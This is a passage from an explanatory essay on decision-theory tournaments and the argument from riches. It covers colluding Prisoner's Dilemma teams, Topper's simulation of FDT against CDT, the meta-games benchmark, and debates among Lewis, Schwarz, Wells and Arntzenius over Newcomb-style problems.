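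Programs that examine behaviour instead of labels can cooperate with a wider range of opponents. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that two versions of PrudentBot with different settings cooperate in equilibrium, as do two grounded simulators with different values of ε.

Extra copies also raise one another's scores, as they did for Howard's MIRROR. In a round robin of N entries where no entry plays itself, k mutually cooperating copies among constant defectors each average

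4 + 3(k − 1)/(N − 1)

With 21 entries, a single copy gets 4 points and five copies get 4.6 each. If the organiser allows multiple submissions, the scores therefore partly reflect how many copies each entrant sends.

The University of Southampton (2004) announced that its team had used colluding programs to win a 2004 contest marking the twentieth anniversary of Axelrod's work. *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament* (Rogers, Dash and colleagues, 2007) describes the method. The organisers had invited multiple submissions, so the researchers entered four teams of 28 programs. The programs could not read one another's code, but each match had repeated rounds, so every program opened with a fixed sequence of moves that let its teammates recognise it. Ordinary members cooperated with their team's leader while it defected against them, and they defected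 against outsiders. The winning leader played Tit for Tat against everyone else and scored 13% more than the best competitor.

In their own experiments, Rogers and colleagues put teams of different sizes into a field of 18 standard strategies. Each move had a 10% chance of going wrong. The table gives the average points per move under Axelrod's payoffs.

| Team size | Team leader | Ordinary Tit for Tat | Best outsider |
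|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.344 | 2.207 | 2.347 |
| 3 | 2.427 | 2.168 | 2.298 |
| 4 | 2.503 | 2.133 | 2.256 |
| 5 | 2.568 | 2.103 | 2.218 |

After the password, the leader and the ordinary Tit for Tat program treat outsiders almost identically, so the growing gap between their scores comes mainly from the leader's helpers. The helpers also lower the scores of everyone outside the team by defecting against them.

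The teams guarded against impostors. Members kept checking a partner's moves after it had given the ordinary password, and defected if it did not cooperate as expected. An outsider could still exploit them by learning the leader's password, but this was unlikely because each pair of programs met only once.

For the 2005 contest, the organisers limited each institution to 20 programs. More researchers entered teams, but Southampton's leader still won the noisy event by 5%. Rogers and colleagues also tested formats meant to weaken teams, including one in which successful programs multiply from one round robin to the next until a single program has taken over. A five-member team won 94% of these contests, compared with 96% of ordinary ones. The members other than the leader survived because they gained more by cooperating with one another than they lost by helping the leader.

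### Topper's evolutionary simulation

Topper used an evolving population to compare FDT with CDT. In each generation, agents accumulate scores over many rounds. The simulation then copies 1% of the agents, favouring high scorers, and removes 1%, favouring low scorers. It also reassigns 0.1% of the population to random types, which can bring back a type that has died out.

The first game is the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used above. The population of 10,000 starts with equal numbers of FDT agents, unconditional cooperators, and defectors. The defectors represent CDT. In each generation, the simulation pairs the agents at random 100 times. Before moving, each agent receives a signal of its opponent's type. The signal is right 90% of the time and otherwise names one of the other two types at random.

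Only the FDT agents use the signal. They know how common each type is, so they can calculate how likely the signal is to be right. They assume that any FDT agent who receives the same signal will make the same choice. At the start, they cooperate if the signal says "FDT" and otherwise defect. Topper's equations give these average payoffs for the first generation:

| | Against CDT | Against cooperators | Against FDT | Overall |
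|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDT | 3.85 | 9.85 | 6.70 | 6.8 |
| CDT | 4.00 | 10.00 | 4.30 | 6.1 |
| Cooperators | 1.00 | 7.00 | 1.30 | 3.1 |

FDT earns slightly less than CDT against the first two types, because it sometimes misclassifies them as FDT agents and cooperates. Its entire lead comes from meetings with other FDT agents. FDT agents came to dominate the population.

Topper then varied the signal accuracy and the payoffs. When the accuracy was 60% or less, FDT agents gained nothing by cooperating, so they always defected and spread no faster than CDT agents. At around 65% they eventually took over. This threshold follows from the payoffs. Once the cooperators have died out and the other two types are equally common, cooperating on an FDT signal has a higher payoff than defecting if the accuracy is above about 64%. FDT also did well in six runs with random prisoner's dilemma payoffs.

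When CDT agents made up 90% of the starting population, FDT still took over, but more slowly. But without mutation, the ratio stayed at about nine to one. Topper reports that FDT agents began cooperating only when the two groups were about equal in size. According to the paper's equations, they should have started when they reached about 6.5% of the population, so the program may not have followed those equations exactly.

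The second game is the transparent version of Newcomb's problem. One box always contains 1,000 points. The other contains 10,000 if the predictor expects the agent to leave the 1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full, and is otherwise empty. The predictor is right 99% of the time. An FDT agent averages

0.99 × 10,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 9,910

and a CDT agent averages

0.01 × 11,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 1,100

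Each of the 3,000 agents plays only against the predictor, so the mix of agents has no effect on these averages. Starting with only CDT agents made no difference after 200 generations, because FDT took over so quickly. Topper also ran six trials with random payoffs and random accuracies above 50%, and FDT quickly dominated in three of them.

In the third game, each agent guesses a number from 0 to 100 and tries to come as close as possible to two thirds of the average guess. The population starts with equal numbers of FDT agents, CDT agents and agents who guess at random. In the first round, the FDT agents guess 21.05, which is exactly two thirds of the average, and the CDT agents guess 23.68. The population eventually settles at about 78% FDT and 22% CDT, even when CDT starts with 80%. When no random guessers are left, FDT and CDT agents both guess zero and score equally well, but mutation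 keeps producing new random guessers.

### What the simulation assumed

Much of FDT's success follows from how Topper set up the games. In the prisoner's dilemma, FDT agents who receive the same signal always act alike, so their assumption about one another is correct by design. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor forecasts each agent's action with a fixed accuracy, without analysing anything, and the two averages above already show which type will spread.

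The simulation also had no impostors. Once the whole population follows FDT, each agent averages 6.70 points. It would get 7 if everyone always cooperated, but the agents still defect when a signal wrongly names another type, a flaw that Topper acknowledges. A defector that sent the same signals as an FDT agent would average

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4

In a population of FDT agents and impostors who fake the FDT signal, the impostors would stay 2.7 points ahead as long as the FDT agents cooperated with anyone who sent that signal. FDT agents who knew how common impostors were would stop cooperating once impostors exceeded four ninths of the population, and everyone would then get 4 points. Topper's conclusion that other types cannot invade an FDT population therefore depends on nobody being able to fake the signal.

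In the guessing game, the CDT agents ignore all other CDT agents when they estimate the average. CDT does not require this, because an agent can predict what others will guess while believing that her own guess has no influence on them. If both types took the whole population into account, both would correctly guess 20 in the first round, and FDT would have no advantage. Topper calls the CDT agents' reasoning in this game rather shallow and suggests that a better approximation may be possible.

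Topper mostly left out EDT because it has problems and is unpopular. EDT agents would also cooperate with their own kind after a reliable enough signal, so the prisoner's dilemma simulation shows the advantage of cooperating with copies but cannot show that FDT is better than EDT. The transparent Newcomb problem could distinguish the two theories, because an EDT agent who sees the larger prize takes both boxes.

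### Dividing ten dollars

A program can do well against copies of itself and still be a poor choice to enter in a tournament. Suppose two programs read each other's code and then each requests a whole number of dollars. If the requests total $10 or less, each program gets what it requested. Otherwise, both get nothing.

One reasonable program asks for $5 of the $10 against a copy of itself, and against an opponent that always makes the same request, it asks for whatever is left. If two entrants submit this program and one then replaces her copy with a one-line program that always asks for $9, the other's program asks for $1, and she gets $9 instead of $5. The original program is therefore not a best reply to itself, so two copies of it are not a program equilibrium.

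Which of the two programs scores higher depends on how common each is. If a share h of the field always asks for $9 and everyone else is accommodating, the averages are

Accommodating program: 5(1 − h) + h = 5 − 4h

Program that asks for $9: 9(1 − h) = 9 − 9h

The program that asks for $9 is ahead until it makes up 80% of the field, where both programs average $1.80. Above 80%, it falls behind because it meets its own copies too often.

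An entrant could instead write a program that always asks for $5. Two such programs are in equilibrium, because neither entrant could get more than $5 by changing her program. But against an opponent that asks for $9, this program gets nothing, while the accommodating program gets $1. In a field containing all three programs, the accommodating program always finishes ahead of the one that asks for $5.

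The case for refusing an opponent that demands $9 depends on why its author wrote it that way. If she expected other programs to give in, a policy of refusing might have discouraged her from submitting it. If she would have submitted it anyway, refusing only costs a dollar. In a single contest, the opponent's code is already fixed when the programs meet, but its author may have written it for the kind of entrants she expected.

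### The meta-games benchmark

A benchmark called meta-games treats the choice of a decision theory as a game. Each "meta-player" picks a theory. The organiser then draws a game at random and randomly assigns one of the chosen theories to each player in it. The same theory can be assigned to several players. The meta-players then learn how well their theories did. A good theory should produce good results if everyone adopts it and resist exploitation by those who choose a different one.

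With only one meta-player, every player follows the same theory, so no rival theory affects the score. In the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs above, FDT programs get 7 points each, but so do programs that always cooperate, which is why the benchmark also accounts for exploitation.

With several meta-players, the mix of theories matters again. If k out of n choose FDT and the others choose CDT, FDT averages 4 + 3k/n, which is the earlier formula with x = k/n. The number of meta-players can also change which choice is best. Suppose everyone else chooses an FDT program that recognises its own kind by a label. A meta-player who joins them gets 7 points. If she chooses the impostor instead, she averages

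10 − 6/n

This is 4 points when she is the only meta-player, 7 when there are two, and 9.4 when there are ten. The impostor is therefore the worse choice with one meta-player, equally good with two, and better with three or more.

Supporters of the benchmark could reply that people in the same position tend to choose alike, so each should pick the theory that works best when everyone adopts it. But how closely their choices match is an empirical question, and an organiser who assumed a close match would be making an assumption about the mix of entrants.

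Resistance to exploitation is also hard to define. In the game of dividing $10, the program that asks for $9 exploits the accommodating program, which settles for $1. The $9 program gets nothing against the program that always asks for $5, but that program gets nothing either. An organiser has to decide whether a theory should protect its own score or deny its opponent a reward.

Several programs may also pass both tests. In the prisoner's dilemma, the copy checker, the prover and PrudentBot each score 7 points if everyone adopts it, and no opponent can exploit them. To rank them, the organiser still needs to know who else is playing. For example, PrudentBot earns 3 points more than the prover against a program that always cooperates. This adds 0.3 points to its average lead if such programs make up a tenth of the field, and nothing if there are none.

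An organiser could publish the payoff for every pair of programs along with the ranking. Readers could then recalculate the scores for any mix of the submitted programs. They would not know how those programs would do against one that nobody had entered.

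## Whether winning shows that a theory is rational

Suppose that everyone accepts the organiser's predictor, problems and field, and that a program following FDT wins by a wide margin. A defender of CDT could accept this result, and might even have submitted the winning program, while still believing that CDT is the correct account of rational choice.

Her position is consistent because the contest raises three separate questions:

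- Which program should an entrant submit?
- What should the program do once it is running and the boxes are in place?
- Which theory correctly describes rational choice?

### Choosing what to submit

An entrant's choice of program affects the forecast, so even a follower of CDT has a causal reason to submit a one-boxer. With a 99% accurate predictor, the expected payoff under CDT is $990,000 for submitting a one-boxer and $11,000 for submitting a two-boxer. A participant questioned a few two-boxers before the 2013 contest, and although this is only anecdotal evidence, their answer was consistent with their view of Newcomb's problem.

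Which program CDT recommends submitting depends on when the boxes are filled. Suppose the organiser uses what she knows about each entrant to forecast which program they will send, and fills the boxes a week before anyone writes any code. No submission can change the contents, so a follower of CDT would submit a two-boxer. Another participant in the 2013 discussion made a similar point about a CDT agent that can easily rewrite itself. It would become an agent that acts much like a TDT agent when predictions are made after the rewrite, and like a CDT agent when they were made before it. The participant concluded that CDT is unstable by its own standards.

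Yudkowsky and Soares imagine offering a CDT agent a binding commitment to one-box, which takes effect before the prediction, and another not to smoke in the smoking lesion problem, which takes effect before the cancer spreads. She accepts the first because it makes a full box much more likely. She refuses the second because she would give up the pleasure of smoking without improving her chance of survival. If she expected her program to face both problems, she would submit one that one-boxes and smokes, as an FDT program does.

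The entrant's decision is easier to analyse than the program's. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* studies the people who submit programs because they face an ordinary strategic choice, which avoids the philosophical disputes about the agent in front of the boxes but leaves them unresolved. Once the program is running for real and the box is full, taking both boxes would pay $1,000 more. The CDT entrant can therefore be glad that she submitted a one-boxer and still say that the program chooses irrationally, unless it might be the simulation.

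### "Why ain'cha rich?"

Many defenders of one-boxing reject this distinction between a good program and a rational choice. They think one-boxing is rational if one-boxers predictably end up richer. Two-boxers know this argument by the taunt "if you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?"

The philosophers Arif Ahmed and Huw Price set out the argument in steps in 2012. One-boxing has a higher average return than two-boxing, and everyone can see that it does. One-boxing therefore foreseeably does better, so CDT recommends the foreseeably worse option to anyone who faces Newcomb's problem.

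Yudkowsky and Soares measure agents by the utility they would get on average if they faced a problem repeatedly. They imagine an agent who faces Newcomb's problem and then the smoking lesion. Her choice about smoking does not affect her risk of cancer, so only the $1,000 value of smoking matters in the comparison. FDT agents average $991,000 from the two problems, EDT agents $990,000 and CDT agents $12,000.

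Allan Gibbard and William Harper argued in 1978 that a rational agent could not consistently both one-box in Newcomb's problem and smoke in the smoking lesion problem. In each problem, something the agent's action cannot affect determines whether she gets the large sum, and she decides whether to take a sure $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that, unlike a lesion, a predictor models the agent's reasoning, so a single rule can recommend both choices.

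David Gauthier, whose conditional cooperator Danielson adapted for his tournaments, gave a more general argument in *Morals by Agreement*. He asked which dispositions benefit the people who have them, and judged particular choices by the dispositions they express. Other people are more willing to make agreements with someone disposed to keep them. If having that disposition is best for her overall, then on Gauthier's view it is rational for her to keep an agreement even when she would gain more by breaking it.

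If Gauthier is right, a tournament could provide evidence about rational action as well as good programs. The winning program would have the most profitable disposition in that field, and its choices would be rational because they express that disposition. But someone could agree that a disposition is worth having and still deny that every act it produces is rational. In his review *On Functional Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz calls it standard lore in decision theory that people are sometimes better off being irrational.

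### A predictor that rewards irrationality

Gibbard and Harper concluded instead from the one-boxers' wealth that if a good predictor richly rewards people it expects to act irrationally, irrational people will become rich. Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), agreed that "the riches were reserved for the irrational". Because the money is in place before anyone chooses, he called these people "pre-rewarded", to avoid suggesting that their irrationality causes the reward.

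Lewis wanted to know whether one-boxers had to accept that a predictor could do this to any theory of rationality. He imagined that it changed sides and began leaving the million for people whom it expected to make the choice that EDT calls irrational. Let p₁ be the probability of a full box given one-boxing, and p₂ the probability given two-boxing. EDT recommends one-boxing when

p₁ > p₂ + 0.001

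where 0.001 represents the $1,000 that a one-boxer gives up. There are three cases:

- If EDT recommends one-boxing, the predictor rewards two-boxers. Then p₁ is close to 0 and p₂ is close to 1, so EDT recommends two-boxing.
- If EDT recommends two-boxing, the predictor rewards one-boxers. Then p₁ is close to 1 and p₂ is close to 0, so EDT recommends one-boxing.
- If EDT is indifferent, the predictor never leaves the million. Then both probabilities are close to 0, so EDT recommends two-boxing for the extra $1,000.

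Each case contradicts itself, so the new problem is impossible. Unlike a CDT agent in Newcomb's problem, an EDT agent can never expect, when she chooses, that the million is waiting only for people who make the choice she considers irrational. Lewis regretfully concluded that one-boxers could consistently reject his moral, and called the dispute a standoff.

The two-boxers' reply depends on comparing agents who face the same boxes. Schwarz explains it in a blog post that shares Lewis's title, *Why ain'cha rich?*. A one-boxer who leaves with $1,000,000 would have received $1,001,000 by taking both boxes, while a two-boxer who leaves with $1,000 would have received nothing by taking one, so only the one-boxer could have left with more. Schwarz compares the one-boxers' argument to advising people to fly first class because first-class passengers are rich. James Joyce, another defender of CDT,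 endorsed the two-boxers' reply in 1999.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer with an imaginary rule, "alphabetical decision theory", which always picks the action that comes first in the alphabet. If a predictor rewarded only people who followed this rule, their wealth would not be evidence that the rule is rational. But the rule does badly almost everywhere else, so there are independent reasons to think it irrational. They argue that nobody can assume the same about one-boxing, since its rationality is the point in dispute. They also count Newcomb's problem as fair, unlike a problem that rewards people for following a particular rule.

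### Equal opportunity

In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Wells develops the two-boxers' reply with a problem called Bluecomb. An observer fills the opaque box for people who appear to have blue eyes and leaves it empty for everyone else. Suppose blue-eyed people tend to one-box and others tend to two-box. The one-boxers become much richer, but only because the observer gives them better opportunities. A blue-eyed one-boxer would have been even richer if she had taken both boxes.

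Wells thinks the same explanation applies to Newcomb's problem. The predictor might scan each person's brain for a property, E, that one-boxers usually have and two-boxers usually lack. People with E would get better opportunities, just as blue-eyed people do in Bluecomb. Wells thinks average wealth is evidence of rationality only if the agents have an equal opportunity to succeed.

The analogy is weaker with a simulating predictor. Eye colour merely accompanies one-boxing, but the predictor detects whether the program outputs "one box" on this input. If the simulated and real runs are alike, a program that outputs "one box" in the simulation cannot take both boxes in the real run. Wells could reply that by the time the program runs, it has no more control over its code than a person has over her eye colour.

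But the entrant who submitted the program did control its code. All the entrants could have submitted the same program, and the predictor would have treated them alike, so the entrants had equal opportunities even though their programs did not. By Wells's own test, then, the scores are good evidence about how well the entrants chose which program to submit. Followers of CDT already agree with the one-boxers about that choice.

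### Two cases against EDT

In *No Regrets*, Arntzenius (2007) considers both CDT and EDT unsatisfactory but dismisses the argument from riches against CDT. He objects to EDT partly because its followers can foresee regretting their choices. In his example, Mary faces a version of Newcomb's problem with $10 and $1 in place of the usual sums. The predictor is 90% reliable, so EDT values one-boxing at $9 and two-boxing at $2.

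Mary types her choice into a computer and then sees what is in the boxes before anyone carries out her instruction. By then she is no longer certain what she typed. If the larger prize is there, one-boxing is worth $10 under EDT and two-boxing is worth $11. If it is not, they are worth $0 and $1. Mary knows in advance that she will wish she had taken both boxes, whatever she sees.

Wells shows how much an EDT agent would pay to avoid this kind of information. Suppose the boxes hold the usual sums, the predictor is 90% reliable, and the agent can look into the opaque box before choosing. She expects $900,000 if she does not look and $101,000 if she does, because after looking she would take both boxes. She would therefore pay up to $799,000 not to look. If she pays less than that, she still ends up richer, on average, than a CDT agent, so the example does not turn the argument from riches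 against EDT.

Arntzenius also described a bet that does make EDT agents poorer. In Schwarz's account, an agent must bet on the Yankees, who win 90% of the time, or the Red Sox, who win the other 10%. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before she bets, a perfect predictor tells her whether her bet will win.

If she is told that she will win, EDT prefers winning $2 on the Red Sox to winning $1 on the Yankees. If she is told that she will lose, EDT prefers losing $1 on the Red Sox to losing $2 on the Yankees. An EDT agent therefore always bets on the Red Sox, who usually lose. Schwarz says that CDT recommends betting on the Yankees. The table gives the results of each policy.

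| | Told she will win | Told she will lose | Average over all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always bets on the Red Sox | +$2, in 10% of rounds | −$1, in 90% of rounds | −$0.70 |
| Always bets on the Yankees | +$1, in 90% of rounds | −$2, in 10% of rounds | +$0.70 |

Ahmed and Price replied to Arntzenius in 2012, and Schwarz reports a version of the answer from a later book by Ahmed. Ahmed argues that what is "foreseeable" depends on the agent's evidence when she chooses. An agent who has learned that she will win can foresee $2 from betting on the Red Sox and only $1 from betting on the Yankees. The Red Sox bettor does better in each of the first two columns, the comparisons that matter to Ahmed. She does worse overall because she hears bad news much more often.

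Schwarz objects that Ahmed has defined "foreseeable" so that the act with the best foreseeable outcome is always the one EDT recommends. If so, the argument from riches assumes EDT instead of supporting it. In Newcomb's problem, a follower of CDT gets more by taking both boxes than she would by taking one, whether the opaque box is full or empty. But she does worse overall than a follower of EDT because she usually finds it empty.

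Wells calls Arntzenius's argument ingenious but subtly unsound. One difficulty is that CDT does not always recommend the Yankees. If the agent is almost certain that she will bet on them and then hears that she will lose her bet, she has strong evidence that the Yankees will lose, so CDT recommends the Red Sox. If she thinks her bet is independent of the result of the game, CDT recommends the Yankees whether she hears that she will win or lose only if she starts out between about 18% and 82% sure of betting on them. A programmer could avoid this by writing a program that always bets on the Yankees, but its success would not show that CDT recommends doing so.

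Wells therefore offers another case, Newcomb Coin Toss. A fair coin determines whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000. The agent can take the box free or, pointlessly, pay $3,000 for it. A predictor has forecast whether she will pay and set a light by these rules:

- If the box contains the cheque and the forecast is that she will take it free, the light is on.
- If the box contains the bill and the forecast is that she will pay, the light is off.
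- In the other two cases, a second coin determines whether the light is on or off.

The agent can look at the light for nothing before deciding, or pay a $2,000 fee to decide without seeing it. With a perfect predictor, EDT gives these values after she looks:

| | Light on | Light off |
|---|---|---|
| Pays $3,000 for the box | $3,000 | −$3,667 |
| Takes it free | $2,667 | −$4,000 |

If the light is on and she pays, for example, the predictor must have forecast that she would, and the box must contain the cheque. She makes $6,000 − $3,000. If she takes the box free with the light on, the chance of a cheque is two thirds, so she expects

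2/3 × $6,000 − 1/3 × $4,000 = $2,667

An EDT agent who looks at the light will therefore pay for the box whatever it shows, although paying does not change the contents, and will lose an average of $2,000. If she pays the fee and does not look, she will take the box without paying for it and lose an average of only $1,000, so she pays the fee. A CDT agent looks, takes the box without paying for it and gains an average of $1,000.

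In this case the two agents have equally good opportunities because a fair coin determines what is in the box. Wells concludes that the CDT agent is richer because she chooses better. An FDT agent who settled on a policy in advance would also take the box without paying the fee, since her policy cannot affect the coin. The case therefore counts against EDT without supporting CDT over FDT. *Why ain't evidentialists rich?* (Weatherson 2024) describes another series of choices in which EDT predictably does worse than CDT.

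Defenders of EDT can reply that the EDT agent loses only because she cannot bind herself to looking at the light and then taking the box for free. Wells accepts that she would bind herself if she could. But the CDT agent cannot bind herself either and still does better, so Wells denies that this inability explains the difference.

In a tournament, an entrant commits herself when she submits a program. An EDT entrant who knew about Newcomb Coin Toss would submit a program that looked at the light, took the box for free, and matched the CDT agent's average of $1,000. A program that recalculated EDT's advice at each stage would lose $1,000. So EDT can recommend submitting a program that does not follow EDT, just as CDT can recommend submitting a one-boxer.

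### Extracting money from a CDT agent

Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer describe a case in which CDT agents knowingly make a losing purchase. A seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and a buyer may take one or neither. The seller has predicted what the buyer will do and put $3 in each box that she expected the buyer not to take. Her predictions are right 75% of the time.

If the buyer takes a box, it contains $3 only when the seller has made a mistake. On average the buyer gets

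0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25

She would do better to buy nothing. But CDT treats the contents as fixed. Whatever the seller predicted, at least one box contains $3, so the two probabilities of finding money add up to at least 1. One of the boxes must therefore have at least a 50% chance of containing $3, and CDT values buying it at no less than

0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50

The CDT agent buys a box and loses 25 cents on average. She can also predict this loss.

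In Newcomb's problem, a poor two-boxer can say that there was never a million for her to take. That reply does not explain the buyer's loss here, because she always has a box with $3 in front of her and usually buys the other one. She can still say that she did not know which box held the money, and that the one she chose seemed likely enough to contain it. But if she knows how well the seller predicts, she also knows that whichever box she buys has only a one in four chance of containing the money.

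If the seller were a perfect simulating predictor, a CDT program that does not randomise would lose its dollar every time. A program that picked a box at random, independently of the simulated run, would find the $3 half the time and gain 50 cents on average. To make that program lose every time too, an organiser would have to give both runs the same random seed.

Yudkowsky and Soares describe a related mistake in a problem called Death in Damascus. Death will come for an agent tomorrow in Damascus or Aleppo and has perfectly predicted which city she will be in. Survival is worth $1,000,000 to her. For $1, she can buy a truly random coin that even Death cannot predict. If she uses it to choose her city, she has a 50% chance of surviving.

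CDT evaluates going to each city as if the agent's choice were independent of Death's location. At least one city then always appears to offer a 50% chance of survival without the coin, so the agent refuses to buy the coin and dies. Schwarz says most defenders of CDT would deny that the theory goes wrong in a well-known case of this kind.

### Schwarz's criticism of FDT

Schwarz argues in his review that whether FDT agents do better than CDT agents depends on how people measure success. He uses a blackmail problem in which paying $1 would save the victim from ruin. FDT recommends refusing because people who would refuse rarely face blackmail. Schwarz replies that the victim is already facing it and can no longer choose to avoid it. He calls FDT's advice insane, but admits that neither he nor Yudkowsky and Soares can prove their judgement from neutral premises.

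As with XOR blackmail, whether paying or refusing wins depends on which cases we count. In a version by Yudkowsky and Soares, a blackmailer demands $1,000 to prevent a loss of $1,000,000. She threatens everyone who would pay and, by mistake, 0.09% of those who would refuse. Refusing costs $100 less than paying on average over all agents, but $999,000 more among those who receive the threat.

Schwarz agrees that the average over all agents answers a sensible question about which decision rule an engineer should build into an agent to maximize its lifetime utility. A tournament entrant is in much the same position as this engineer. But Schwarz points out that even an engineer would avoid FDT in an environment that punished agents for following it.

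A commenter replied that when predictors are only very reliable, the situations where CDT agents do better are less common than those where FDT agents do better, so FDT still does better overall. Schwarz accepted that selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population. But he thought a better test was which theory gives better results across a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how the agents came to face them. He said selfish CDT agents generally do better by that test, but he could not prove that the test was the right one.

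In Procreation, another of Schwarz's examples, a man knows that having children would make him miserable. He believes his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, he would probably not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. FDT therefore recommends that he have children. Unlike refusing blackmail, this does not protect him from a threat in his own life. A CDT agent in the same position remains childless and has a better life. Schwarz says he cannot see a meaningful statistical sense in which FDT agents do better here.

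He also suggests that an engineer could get many of FDT's advantages by changing an agent's values while keeping CDT. In his version of the prisoner's dilemma, two clones each serve one year if both stay silent and five years if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves ten years. A CDT agent who cares equally about both sentences wants to minimise their total. If her clone stays silent, the total is two years when she does the same and ten when she confesses. If her clone confesses, the total is ten years either way. She therefore does at least as well by staying silent.

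This may be a good way to build an agent for ordinary life, but it would not automatically produce a good tournament entry. With Howard's payoffs, a CDT program that valued its opponent's points as highly as its own would cooperate with everyone, including constant defectors. To do well, it would need more selective values, such as a preference for punishing defectors. If such a program won, the result would reflect those values as well as CDT. Schwarz accepts that his caring CDT agent would two-box in Newcomb's problem, but thinks such situations practically never arise in a world like ours.

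His review also questions whether FDT gives definite advice, since FDT has to reason from false statements about its own output. If anything follows from a mathematical falsehood, then the false statement that FDT recommends two-boxing implies both that the opaque box is empty and that it contains a million. A successful program would show that its author had found a workable way to calculate the results, but that method might come from the author and not from FDT.

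### What the comparison holds fixed

Schwarz thinks that comparisons of wealth are relevant only when agents face the same choice, and that the sides disagree about what counts as the same choice. He holds every relevant fact outside the agent's control fixed, including the contents of the boxes. Ahmed holds fixed the information the agent has when she chooses. FDT's defenders usually compare everyone who enters a problem under the same rules, whatever they later find in the boxes. The table shows who does better under each comparison.

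| What the agents share | Newcomb's problem | Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes | Arntzenius's bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| All relevant facts outside their control | Two-boxer | Two-boxer | Yankees bettor |
| Their information when they choose | One-boxer | Two-boxer | Red Sox bettor |
| The rules of the problem | One-boxer | One-boxer | Yankees bettor |

The first row matches the advice usually attributed to CDT, the second matches EDT's, and the third matches the policies FDT favours. Schwarz admits he has no independent justification for his own comparison and thinks his opponents have none for theirs. He concludes that the argument from riches always begs the question.

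Wells's Newcomb Coin Toss is harder for him to dismiss in this way, because everyone starts with the same rules and an equal chance of a cheque. But an EDT agent knows that she would pay for the box after seeing the light, and a CDT agent knows that she would not, so a defender of EDT could say that their information differs from the start.

*Riches and Rationality* is a dialogue that begins from the same disagreement, between a one-boxer named Erica and a two-boxer named Chloe. Chloe objects that the comparison is unfair because Erica had more money in front of her. Chloe eventually adopts a new causal theory, on which the sign of rationality is the wealth people create over the long run rather than the wealth they end up with.

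The sides also disagree about what should be judged rational or irrational. Lewis and Schwarz judge a single act by the agent's circumstances. EDT also evaluates single acts, but by what they indicate about the outcome. Gauthier judges dispositions first and acts second, and UDT evaluates a whole policy. If someone sees $1,000,000 in a transparent box and takes only that box, she has given up $1,000 for nothing if we judge her act, but if we judge her policy, she has done what people must be willing to do to find the million there.

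A tournament most directly evaluates policies. If it records every round, its average scores show how much each program earns under the chosen rules, which is the comparison in the third row. If the predictor sometimes makes mistakes, the organiser could also sort the rounds of Newcomb's problem by whether the opaque box was full or empty. Two-boxers would then earn $1,000 more than one-boxers in each group. She could not make this comparison with a perfect predictor, because only one-boxers would have a full box and only two-boxers an empty one. The claim that a one-boxer would have earned $1,000 more by taking both boxes would then be about a case that never occurs in the tournament.
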